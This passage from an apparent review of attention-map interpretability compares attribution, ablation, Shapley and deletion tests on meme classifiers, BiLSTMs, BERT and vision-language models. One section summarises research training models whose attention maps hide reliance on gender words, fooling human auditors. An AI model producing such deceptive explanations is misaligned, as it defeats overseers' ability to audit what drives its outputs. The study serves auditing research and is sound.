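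Parcalabescu and Frank rejected attention weights as a basis for the measure, partly because they don't show when an input counted against the output. It is also unclear how to combine attention within the text, within the image and in each direction between them into one share. They also rejected measures based on accuracy. If a model relied on the image but misread it, its answer would be wrong with or without the image, so such a measure would give the image no importance.

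MM-SHAP is an estimate, because the number of possible sets $S$ doubles with every added word or patch. For a total of $p$ words and patches, Parcalabescu and Frank sample $2p+1$ random sets and expect the errors to average out over a dataset. But MM-SHAP uses absolute values, which can't cancel out, so a patch with no influence will usually still get a small positive value. When there are similar numbers of words and patches, this probably moves the share towards 50%.

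Parcalabescu and Frank found that the text's share varied with the task for LXMERT, a two-stream model like ViLBERT. It was 51.5% when the model answered questions about images. When the model judged whether a caption fitted a photograph, the share was 35.5% for fitting captions and 62.8% for random ones. Measures based on accuracy suggest that the text matters more than the image in question answering. LXMERT answered 72.5% of the questions correctly with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank note that this gap reflects the task more than the model, since a question like "How many...?" at least shows that the answer is a number.

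They also found that the text's average share differed between models on the same task. On a benchmark of captions with small errors, it was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP, and between 56% and 62% for four versions of a model called ALBEF. A finding about one vision-language transformer therefore may not hold for another. Cao and colleagues had described text as dominant in LXMERT based on attention weights, which is inconsistent with the 41.9% share.

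### A text share of 83% for memes

In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) applied Shapley values to hateful-meme classifiers they had trained on three datasets: Facebook's memes, memes about Covid-19 and US politics, and misogynistic memes. On average, the text accounted for 83% of the attribution.

This result comes from a different model than Hee and colleagues used, so the apparent contradiction may not be real. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested VisualBERT in other experiments, but they computed shares only for a classifier that processes the text with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and the image with ResNet, an image-recognition network, and combines the two results at the end. Kiela and colleagues had found that a classifier of this kind did no better than one that used only the text, so one would expect its text share to be high. VisualBERT's could be much lower.

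The method may also differ from MM-SHAP, which adds up the absolute values of the Shapley values. Aggarwal and colleagues say that they follow Parcalabescu and Frank, but their printed algorithm keeps the signs. Suppose the text has two words with values of 0.5 and −0.4 and the image has one patch with a value of 0.1. The text's share is $0.9/1.0=90\%$ with absolute values but $0.1/0.2=50\%$ with signs, because the two words mostly cancel. If the code matches the printed algorithm, the 83% isn't comparable with shares from MM-SHAP.

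When Aggarwal and colleagues appended an automatically generated description of the image to each meme's text, the text's share fell to 52%, which is surprising because the description is itself text. They suggest that the classifier connects the description with the picture and therefore uses the picture more. The longer text also makes the method divide the image into more patches, which could have affected the share. But the classifier also got worse, with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falling from 0.62 to 0.48 on Facebook's memes. A more even split between the modalities doesn't help if the model doesn't use the image well.

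Aggarwal and colleagues mention an earlier study, *Understanding the Generalizability of Hateful Memes Detection Models Against COVID-19-related Hateful Memes* (2022), which found the image to be twice as important as the text. That study used gradients, as Hee and colleagues did. Gradients may tend to favour the image in these classifiers, but two studies are too few to tell, and their models and memes differ.

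### Changing half of a meme

Masking creates inputs that no user would upload, such as a meme with black squares. Replacing the text or the image with a different one avoids this. Aggarwal and colleagues started from 100 hateful memes showing well-known people and made harmless variants. They made the image variants by replacing the person by hand, for instance Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler, and the text variants with Polyjuice, a program that rewrites sentences.

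The classifier that joins text and image at the end did better on the text variants, as its F1 scores show:

| Training data | Text changed | Image changed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's memes | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Misogynistic memes | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Covid-19 and US politics | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Across all the versions tested, including those with image descriptions, the difference averaged 0.18. A classifier that mostly ignores the image would produce this pattern, because it would still label a meme hateful based on the text when a change to the image alone meant the meme was no longer hateful.

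But a change to the image may be harder to notice than a change to the text. Telling Hitler from Anne Frank requires recognising a face and knowing who the person was, while a rewritten sentence may just lack the offensive word. A classifier could rely on the image for many memes and still fail this test because it doesn't recognise the people.

In another experiment, they compared VisualBERT with a text-only BERT trained on about 107,000 posts from hate-speech datasets. On Facebook's memes, the text-only BERT had an F1 score of 0.52. VisualBERT scored 0.51 when trained on one of the other two meme datasets, and 0.66 when trained on Facebook's own memes. Whatever VisualBERT had learned about images from other memes gave it no advantage over a model that had never seen one. The images could explain its higher score after training on Facebook's memes, but so could patterns in the wording of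 that dataset.

Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, used the benign confounders that come with the Hateful Memes dataset. They found 162 hateful memes with a harmless partner, which differed in the image in 78 cases and in the text in 84. Most memes had only one kind of partner, so they made the missing kind by combining the meme's text or image with random material. If $\theta$ is the classifier's output, $T_1$ and $I_1$ are the text and image of the hateful meme, and $T_0$ and $I_0$ are their replacements, they measure

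$$\mathrm{miATE}=\theta(T_1,I_1)-\theta(T_1,I_0)-\theta(T_0,I_1)$$

A classifier that gives the hateful meme 0.9 and both harmless variants 0.1 has a value of $0.9-0.1-0.1=0.7$. One that looks only at the text also gives 0.9 to the variant with the new image, so its value is $0.9-0.9-0.1=-0.1$. An image-only classifier gets −0.1 too. A high value therefore shows that the verdict needed both modalities, but a low value doesn't show which one the classifier used. Finding that out requires comparing the two kinds of variant separately. Zero has no special meaning either, since a classifier that always answers 0.5 gets −0.5.

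Miyanishi and Nguyen then looked for this effect in the attention weights. They applied integrated gradients to the weights instead of the inputs, with all weights at zero as the baseline. They averaged the results separately for links within the text, links within the image and links between the two. They then subtracted the values for the harmless variants from those for the hateful memes. They report that the separate averages describe the causal effect accurately, while a single average over all links doesn't. If so, comparing only the image with the text leaves out the links between them, which matter most for memes that are hateful only as a combination. The result comes from combining the weights with gradients and averaging over many memes, so it doesn't make a plain attention map for one meme more reliable.

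### Vision-language models

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to VLMs that generate their answers. They compute a set of Shapley values for each word of an answer and divide each set by the sum of its absolute values, so that every word counts equally. They then average the results and compute the text's share from that average.

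Four models with 7 billion parameters each, released between October 2023 and August 2024, were tested on 100 examples from each dataset. When the models answered questions about images, the text's share was 87% for BakLLaVA, 97% and 89% for two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and 85% for mPLUG-Owl3. The older encoders had been much more balanced between text and image.

A high text share doesn't mean that a model ignores the image. The text includes the question and the instructions, which the model needs to answer. If someone asks what colour the car is, hiding the word "colour" may change the answer, while hiding one patch of the car may not, because the other patches show the same colour. The longer prompts that VLMs need may also explain some of the difference from the older encoders.

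The text's share also changes with what the model is writing. It was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers than when they gave the answers themselves. The drop was larger when they reasoned before answering than when they explained an answer afterwards. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would rely on the image to justify a decision it made largely without it. One possible reason is that an explanation has to mention details of the picture that a one-word answer doesn't need. So an explanation can describe the picture in detail even if the picture had little influence on the answer.

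### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different models and tasks. But different measures can also disagree about the same prediction and all be right. In the toy classifier with $F=0.5\,t+2\,v$, the meme with $t=1$ and $v=0.1$ scores 0.7. The gradient is four times as large for the image as for the text. But setting each input to zero in turn lowers the score by 0.5 for the text and 0.2 for the image, so the text gets 71% of the credit.

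Suppose the classifier flags any meme with a score above 0.4. Replacing the picture with a flattering one ($v=-0.3$) lowers the score to −0.1, so the classifier no longer flags the meme. Replacing the text with a milder one ($t=0.6$) lowers the score only to 0.5, so the classifier still flags it. By this test, the image determines the classification, although the text contributed most of the score.

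The measures therefore answer different questions:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Gradients | How strongly does the output respond to a very small change in the image or the text? |
| Classifiers trained on one modality | How much can a classifier learn from the image or the text alone? |
| Input ablation | How much worse are the model's predictions without the image or the text? |
| Shapley values | How should we divide the difference between the output for the full meme and the output for a masked one? |
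| Confounders | Does the output change when a new image or a new text makes the meme harmless? |

Classifiers trained on only the images or only the text can help a developer decide whether a dataset's images are worth processing. Replacing the image in a particular meme tests whether the classifier would have classified the meme as acceptable with a different picture. Shapley values are better suited to comparing how much different models rely on the image, provided that researchers hide inputs in the same way for all of them.

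The gradient table does not show which modality contributed more in the four models that Hee and colleagues trained. The baseline scores suggest that the image helps VisualBERT but that the text is more informative. Confounders would give more direct evidence about what changes the models' predictions. They were available in the development set that Hee and colleagues used for their gradients, and Miyanishi and Nguyen took their 162 hateful memes and harmless partners mainly from that set.

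## Experiments that change the attention weights

If a prediction depends on the words with the most attention, moving that attention to other words should change the prediction. In 2019, researchers began testing this on text classifiers by altering the attention weights and recomputing the output. The output often hardly changed, and researchers then disagreed about whether this counts against attention maps as explanations.

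### Very different weights, almost the same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight, and the classifier uses the weighted average of the vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

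According to Jain and Wallace, attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

For the first, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Where the table gives a range, the average differed between classes.

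| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20News) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
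| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the BiLSTM, attention agreed only weakly with either measure, though the two measures agreed much better with each other on nearly every dataset. The last column shows much stronger agreement for a simpler model that encodes each word without looking at its neighbours. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's vectors cause the weak agreement, because the vector for one word can contain information from all the others. They concede that gradients are not ground truth, and that a long tail of irrelevant words may lower τ. But irrelevant words should have lowered τ in the simpler model too.

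They then changed the weights but not the vectors. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight and the model's output was 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. Across 100 random shuffles of the weights, the median change in this output was only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

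This is easy if the vectors are alike. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the evidence from "waste" so widely that each word's vector alone would produce a score of −4.6 (a probability of 0.01). Any weights that sum to 1 then produce the same score. Bastings and Filippova (2020) report in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that Mohankumar and colleagues found very similar vectors within a text in LSTMs. When Mohankumar's team trained the vectors to be more diverse, erasing the highly weighted ones changed decisions more easily.

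However, when the model had detected diabetes in a hospital record, shifting the attention weights to other words changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words are enough to identify such cases.

### Objections to altering the weights alone

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. The attention layer learns its weights together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace disconnected it and inserted weights that no model had produced, chosen separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier has a single output, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

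Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the altered weights. The objection is a good reason not to call the altered map an equally good explanation. But it doesn't refute the finding that, once a BiLSTM has computed its vectors, the output often depends little on how the attention layer weights them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, again using BiLSTMs. They checked whether each task needs attention by training models with the same weight on every word. On business and world news, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On diabetes, it was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones. They dropped the two news datasets because experiments on a model that doesn't need its attention weights can't show whether such weights explain anything.

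To measure how much attention maps vary without deliberate changes, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The maps stayed similar for the short film reviews but differed widely for hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights for those records less remarkable. The variation also gives users of attention maps reason for concern, because they would have seen a different map if training had started from different random numbers.

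Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that learned them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and averages the results using weights fixed in advance. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
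| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they are far from arbitrary. The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention. It minimised

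$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

where $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ are the predictions of the adversary and the original, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL measures how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary has much less freedom than a search that treats each text separately.

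It still succeeded on some datasets. On IMDb, one adversary's attention had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum, while its F1 score was 0.905, compared with the original's 0.902. On the diabetes dataset, an adversary at a similar distance (0.646) had an F1 score of 0.690, compared with the original's 0.775. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy.

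As the table shows, the simple network mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights. On IMDb, it did worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training gives the attention layer real information about which words matter. They describe this as a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model, which limits its use as evidence of faithfulness. The word "waste" may be useful to any classifier of film reviews, but the BiLSTM could still have relied on a neighbouring word's vector.

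### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, without tracing those vectors back to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, zeroing the largest leaves 0.6 and 0.4. The models classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

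Zeroing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither changed the model's decision. These figures are for models whose last attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often repeated, so that several sentences in a question about sport would each be enough to identify the topic.

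They then zeroed weights one at a time, in order of either attention or the gradient with respect to each weight, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before applying attention, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer weights zeroed at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The comparison somewhat favours gradients, which by definition predict the effect of small changes to the weights. Even so, it shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, which again suggests that mixing is much of the reason weight size is a poor guide.

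### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection about disconnected weights by changing the training. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "he" and "Ms.", and penalised the model for attending to them. With $m_i=1$ for these words and 0 for the others, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

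With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 4.6 if the impermissible words get 99% of the attention and 0.01 if they get 1%. The model computes the resulting weights itself, so a user who looked at an attention map would see those weights.

One of the models was BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The table gives its accuracy and the share of its attention on impermissible words, averaged over heads.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention | With penalty: accuracy, attention |
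|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Gender of a person in a biography | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Film review with an unrelated sentence added | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |

In the last task, the whole review was impermissible, and the only permitted text was a random opening sentence from Wikipedia. A model that ignored the review could only guess, so BERT must have used words from the review even though they received almost no attention.

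Because an auditor might check each head instead of the average, Pruthi and colleagues also penalised the highest attention any head gave to the impermissible words. On the gender task, this maximum fell from 99.7% to under 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%.

The simpler models show two ways to use words that get little attention. The BiLSTM passed information about a pronoun to the neighbouring words, so it still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time when Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero. A model without connections between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, which compensated for their tiny weights. Hiding the reliance on certain words sometimes lowered accuracy, as on the film reviews, where the BiLSTM's fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

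Pruthi and colleagues then showed attention maps from BiLSTMs to three graduate students, who judged whether gender had influenced each prediction of "physician" or "surgeon". The students said it had for 66% of predictions with the original maps and for none with the manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The manipulated maps scored 2.67, not much less than the originals' 3.00. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

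Low attention to a word therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores it, especially when the person who trained the model has a reason to make it look unbiased. Ordinary training doesn't include the penalty, so this doesn't mean that a typical classifier's attention weights hide which words it uses.

### One explanation or the only one

Jain and Wallace's argument from altered weights depends on explanations being exclusive. If one attention map highlights "waste" and another highlights "was" for the same output, they argue, both words can't be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility, and would want the model to highlight all the plausible explanations, though they accept that others may be satisfied with one that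 is sufficient.

Who is right depends on why the second map produces the same output. If a picture contains two skunks and either is enough for the model's answer, a map that highlights only one of them is true but incomplete. In the film review, attention to "was" probably gives the same output because the vector for "was" already contains information from "waste", so the second map highlights a word that did not itself contribute. That also casts doubt on the first map, since reading either map as an explanation assumes that a vector represents the word at its position.

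The trained adversary is a separate model, and two models can reach the same predictions for different reasons. Each attention map could therefore be faithful to its own model, so the adversary can't prove that the original map is wrong. But it does show that good predictions are no evidence that a map is faithful, because a model with a very different map can make the same predictions.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, still cites exclusivity as a requirement for faithful attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the requirement if an explanation is meant to identify the inputs responsible for a prediction. They reject it if an explanation only has to be plausible, and point out that testing plausibility would require asking people, which Jain and Wallace didn't do. To this extent the two sides were answering different questions, since Jain and Wallace had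 said from the start that they were asking about faithfulness.

Plausibility is a weak defence of attention maps. The students in Pruthi and colleagues' study were misled because they found the manipulated maps fairly convincing. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, though trust is a doubtful goal unless the model deserves it. They studied only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation even there.

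### The case for attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova think the dispute overlooks a simpler question, which is why anyone should use attention as an explanation when attribution methods exist. Both sides want to know which words mattered most for a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients or LRP are designed for this purpose and typically take into account the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point in it. They also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients directly.

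Convenience is also a weak argument for attention, since many attribution methods need only one extra backward pass. Bastings and Filippova don't recommend a particular method, and they concede that some are unreliable. They also consider it legitimate to study what attention heads do, or to use attention for other goals. In one study they cite, people finished a task faster with attention maps when the model had learned its attention from human annotations.

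Their argument is convincing for claims about what an output depended on. It doesn't apply to whether a head has matched "smell" to the skunk, because the weights themselves are the evidence for that. Researchers who choose attribution must still decide which attribution method to believe, as the conflicting results on image and text in meme classifiers show.

### From one attention layer to many heads

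*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly tested encoders on classification. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) nevertheless cites, as general background, the finding that attention weights can change without much effect on the output. How far this finding applies to vision-language transformers depends on why the changes had so little effect.

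Multimodal transformers also mix information between positions, and they do so in every layer. When they have a single output, there is similar freedom to change the attention weights without changing the output much. A hateful-meme classifier turns more than a hundred words and image regions into one score, much as a sentiment classifier does with the words of a review. VLMs that generate text choose among many possible words, which probably leaves less freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in Jain and Wallace's results, shuffling the weights affected the output much more on the CNN questions, where the model had to pick the right name from an article.

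The finding that some tasks hardly need attention is less likely to apply to multimodal transformers. A BiLSTM can pass information between words through its recurrent connections, but a transformer can do so only through attention. Tasks with two inputs also seem to need attention more. In Pruthi and colleagues' translation experiment, a recurrent model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 18.5 when every word got the same attention weight. Relating a question to an image also involves two inputs, so in this respect it is closer to translation than to sentiment analysis.

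Pruthi and colleagues' result applies most directly to VisualBERT, which builds on BERT and has the same number of layers and heads. Hee and colleagues inferred from the low attention between "Islamic" and the image regions that a bias lay in the text alone. If BERT can use words that it gives almost no attention, low weights can't support that inference.

Changing a single attention weight is a smaller intervention in a many-headed model than in a BiLSTM, because it leaves the other heads and the residual connection unchanged. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), a study of language models, multiplies one weight in one head by a chosen factor. It notes that two earlier studies using this technique got different results, probably because one rescaled the head's attention to a single position and the other rescaled its attention to all positions. When an intervention has no effect, the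 result is also hard to interpret unless the attention actually moved. Before comparing the models' behaviour, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* confirms that between 16% and 24% of the attention moved.

In VLMs, the effect of changing attention depends on which weights are changed. When Kang and colleagues blocked LLaVA's attention to visual sinks, its performance hardly changed, as the 2019 results would suggest, but blocking its attention to randomly chosen visual tokens made it perform worse. The brightest spots on the attention map could therefore be irrelevant even though the model depended heavily on its attention weights as a whole.

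Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested VisualBERT, LXMERT and two simpler attention models on questions about images. They removed the input with the highest attention and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. If confidence rose, the input had been lowering the model's confidence in the answer, and they counted the attention map as a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing an input, one of which was to set the attention on it to zero.

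On the VQA 2.0 question set, plain attention weights failed this test 40% of the time. That is a poor result, because random fluctuations alone would raise confidence about half the time. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the failures to 6%. Part of the improvement came from the gradient's sign, which adds information because attention weights are always positive. Using only the sign reduced the failures to 27%, and using only the gradient's size reduced them to 25%, so both matter. Plain attention maps still did fairly well on some of the usual measures of faithfulness, which consider how much an input matters but not in which direction.

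Researchers can also design a model so that its output has to depend on its attention weights. *TAB* (2024) describes a VLM that reports what has changed between two pictures. It has a bottleneck with a single attention head, where a comparable model has twelve. When the researchers corrected a wrong attention map, the captions matched the reference more often. When they set the whole map to zero, the model reported no change, whatever the pictures showed. The model's output clearly depends on the map, although the vector for a heavily weighted patch may still contain information from elsewhere in the picture.

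## Experiments that delete what the attention map highlights

In a deletion test, researchers remove the part of the input that an attention map highlights, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Most people who look at an attention map want to know which part of the picture mattered. Deletion tests this more directly than changing the attention weights, which can show how sensitive the output is to those weights. Because the whole network processes the altered input, the test also captures the effect of information that reached the output through other heads or through the residual connection. Attention maps' results in these tests have ranged from no better than chance to very good, largely because researchers tested different kinds of maps on different tasks.

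### How a deletion test works

A classifier might give the skunk meme a 0.9 probability of being mean, but only 0.3 if it sees just the text. We cut the picture into four parts and remove them one by one, starting with the part that is brightest in the attention map. If the map correctly ranks the skunk first, the probability might drop to 0.4 after the first removal and to 0.3 after the second, then stay there. In a random order, it might fall more slowly, through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.3. A common summary is the area under the curve that plots the probability against the share of the picture removed, from 0 to 1. Here the area is 0.40 for the map's order and 0.63 for the random order, and the smaller area means the probability fell sooner. Other tests remove a fixed share of the picture once and count how many answers change.

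Deleting squares in random order is an essential control, because damage to any part of a picture can change the output. Training photographs rarely contain grey squares, so the squares themselves may change the output, rather than the loss of what they cover. Comparing the results with those from deleting the same number of random squares corrects for most of this effect.

The control has to use the same model and answers as the experiment, since some answers change more easily than others. *AnswerMap* looked at cases where a VLM had said an object was in the picture. Removing random parts of the picture overturned 1.4% of these claims when the object was there and 11.2% when the model had hallucinated it.

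Random squares can also hit the important region by accident. *AnswerMap* divides the picture into 64 cells and removes eight. Eight cells drawn at random have a 68% chance of including at least one of any particular eight. *AnswerMap* therefore adds a second control, which removes only cells that none of the tested maps highlighted. On questions about text in photographs, removing ordinary random cells changed 8.2% of correct answers, and removing cells that no map highlighted changed 3.3%.

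### Early results for VisualBERT and LXMERT

Chefer and colleagues used deletion to evaluate their gradient-weighted method on 10,000 questions about images. They removed image regions or words step by step, in both directions of each method's ranking, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked inputs are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The table gives the areas for LXMERT, multiplied by 100.

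| Removed inputs and method | Highest first | Lowest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions, attention in the last layer | 54.17 | 61.34 | 7.17 |
| Image regions, rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 1.41 |
| Image regions, gradient-weighted attention | 51.10 | 63.24 | 12.14 |
| Words, attention in the last layer | 32.56 | 38.32 | 5.76 |
| Words, rollout | 39.29 | 32.05 | −7.24 |
| Words, gradient-weighted attention | 21.61 | 48.70 | 27.09 |

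The published comparison doesn't include a random order, but a random order would score zero on average in the last column, because its two areas would be equal on average. Measured against zero, the attention weights contained some information about which regions and words mattered, though much less than the gradient-weighted version. Rollout was barely informative for the image and misleading for the text, where accuracy fell faster when the words it ranked lowest were removed first.

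Rollout was at a disadvantage here because it covers only attention within one sequence. Chefer and colleagues had to extend it to LXMERT's links between image and text, so the result partly reflects their extension. On an image classifier with only one sequence, rollout did better than the last layer's attention, with an area of 20.05 compared with 23.99 when the highest-ranked patches were removed first.

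The differences for the image are small partly because LXMERT can answer some questions without the image. Chefer and colleagues note that accuracy never reached zero, even with every region removed, because the model still had the question. The methods ranked similarly on VisualBERT, the model behind the published maps of slurs. Gradient-weighted attention did better than plain attention and rollout for both words and regions.

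Liu and colleagues, whose sign test showed that plain attention often highlights inputs that lower the model's confidence, did include a random ranking. The table shows their averages for VisualBERT and LXMERT on two sets of questions about images. The middle column shows how much the probability of the model's answer fell on average after removing the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the inputs. The last column shows how often the highest-ranked input had the opposite effect on the answer to the one its score indicated.

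| Ranking | Fall in probability | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 0.136 | 45.4% |
| Attention rollout | 0.073 | 43.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.120 | 41.9% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.318 | 21.2% |

Plain attention did almost five times as well as chance in the deletion test but practically no better than chance in the sign test. Both results can be true because the deletion test removes many inputs together. If the brightest region on the map lowers the model's confidence and the next nine raise it, removing all ten still makes the model less confident. Liu and colleagues found that the input with the second-highest attention weight usually supported the answer. A map can therefore highlight a useful area even when its brightest spot is evidence against the answer.

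Integrated gradients, a method designed for attribution, did slightly worse than plain attention in the deletion test. It was the best method in simpler models with a single attention layer, with a fall of 0.370 compared with 0.248 for attention. In a separate experiment on text classifiers, adding layers made nearly every method worse at identifying the direction of an input's effect. The advice to replace attention with attribution is therefore too general for deep multimodal models, where the choice of attribution method matters a lot.

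Researchers can remove an input by taking it out of the sequence, by replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros, or by setting all attention to it to zero. Liu and colleagues averaged over these three methods because each creates a different kind of unfamiliar input, but they still list the reliance on changes in confidence as a limitation.

### Deleting an eighth of the picture

*AnswerMap* tested several kinds of map on a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B. For each question the model answered correctly, the researchers greyed out the eight cells with the highest values on the map, out of 64 (12.5% of the picture), and asked the question again. The questions came from TextVQA, which is about text in photographs, such as the name on a sign, and GQA, which is about objects and how they relate. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

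| Cells removed according to | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, selected layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation map (TAM) | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| *AnswerMap*'s own method | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Random cells outside every map | 3.3% | 2.7% |

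On TextVQA, deleting the cells that attention highlighted changed answers more than twice as often as deleting random cells. Blurring the cells instead of covering them gave nearly the same result (19.3% against 8.7%), so the grey colour didn't cause the difference. With 400 questions, a difference of this size is unlikely to be chance, but rollout's lead of 1.3 points over random cells could easily be chance. On GQA, neither attention nor rollout did better than random cells.

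The researchers conclude that attention fails the test. That is fair for GQA but too harsh for TextVQA, where attention was a weak guide but clearly better than none. They were also promoting a rival method, and two features of the comparison favour it.

The winning method already changes the picture and observes the model's output. It cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether it contains what the question is about. A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Occlusion, which came second, covers one cell at a time and records how the output changes. Both methods run the model many times on something close to the deletion test (16 times for the strips and 65 for occlusion), whereas attention weights come from a single run. On three other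 VLMs, the strips beat occlusion by less than a point. The results therefore mostly show the value of experimenting on the picture, though *AnswerMap* didn't report attention's deletion results for those models.

The other problem is the choice of attention layer. The researchers chose it on a different task, by comparing each layer's map with the place the model pointed to when asked to locate an object. The selected layer's average attention position correlated better with the place the model pointed to, but the layer did worse than the last layer on two other measures of agreement. Another layer, or a few well-chosen heads, might have done better at deletion.

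*AnswerMap* tested a version of the localisation heads that Kang and colleagues found, and deleting the cells these heads highlighted had no more effect than deleting random cells. But it chose the heads separately for each picture, a shortcut that had made localisation much less accurate in Kang and colleagues' tests. It did not test a fixed set of heads chosen beforehand on many pictures.

### When either the picture or the text is enough

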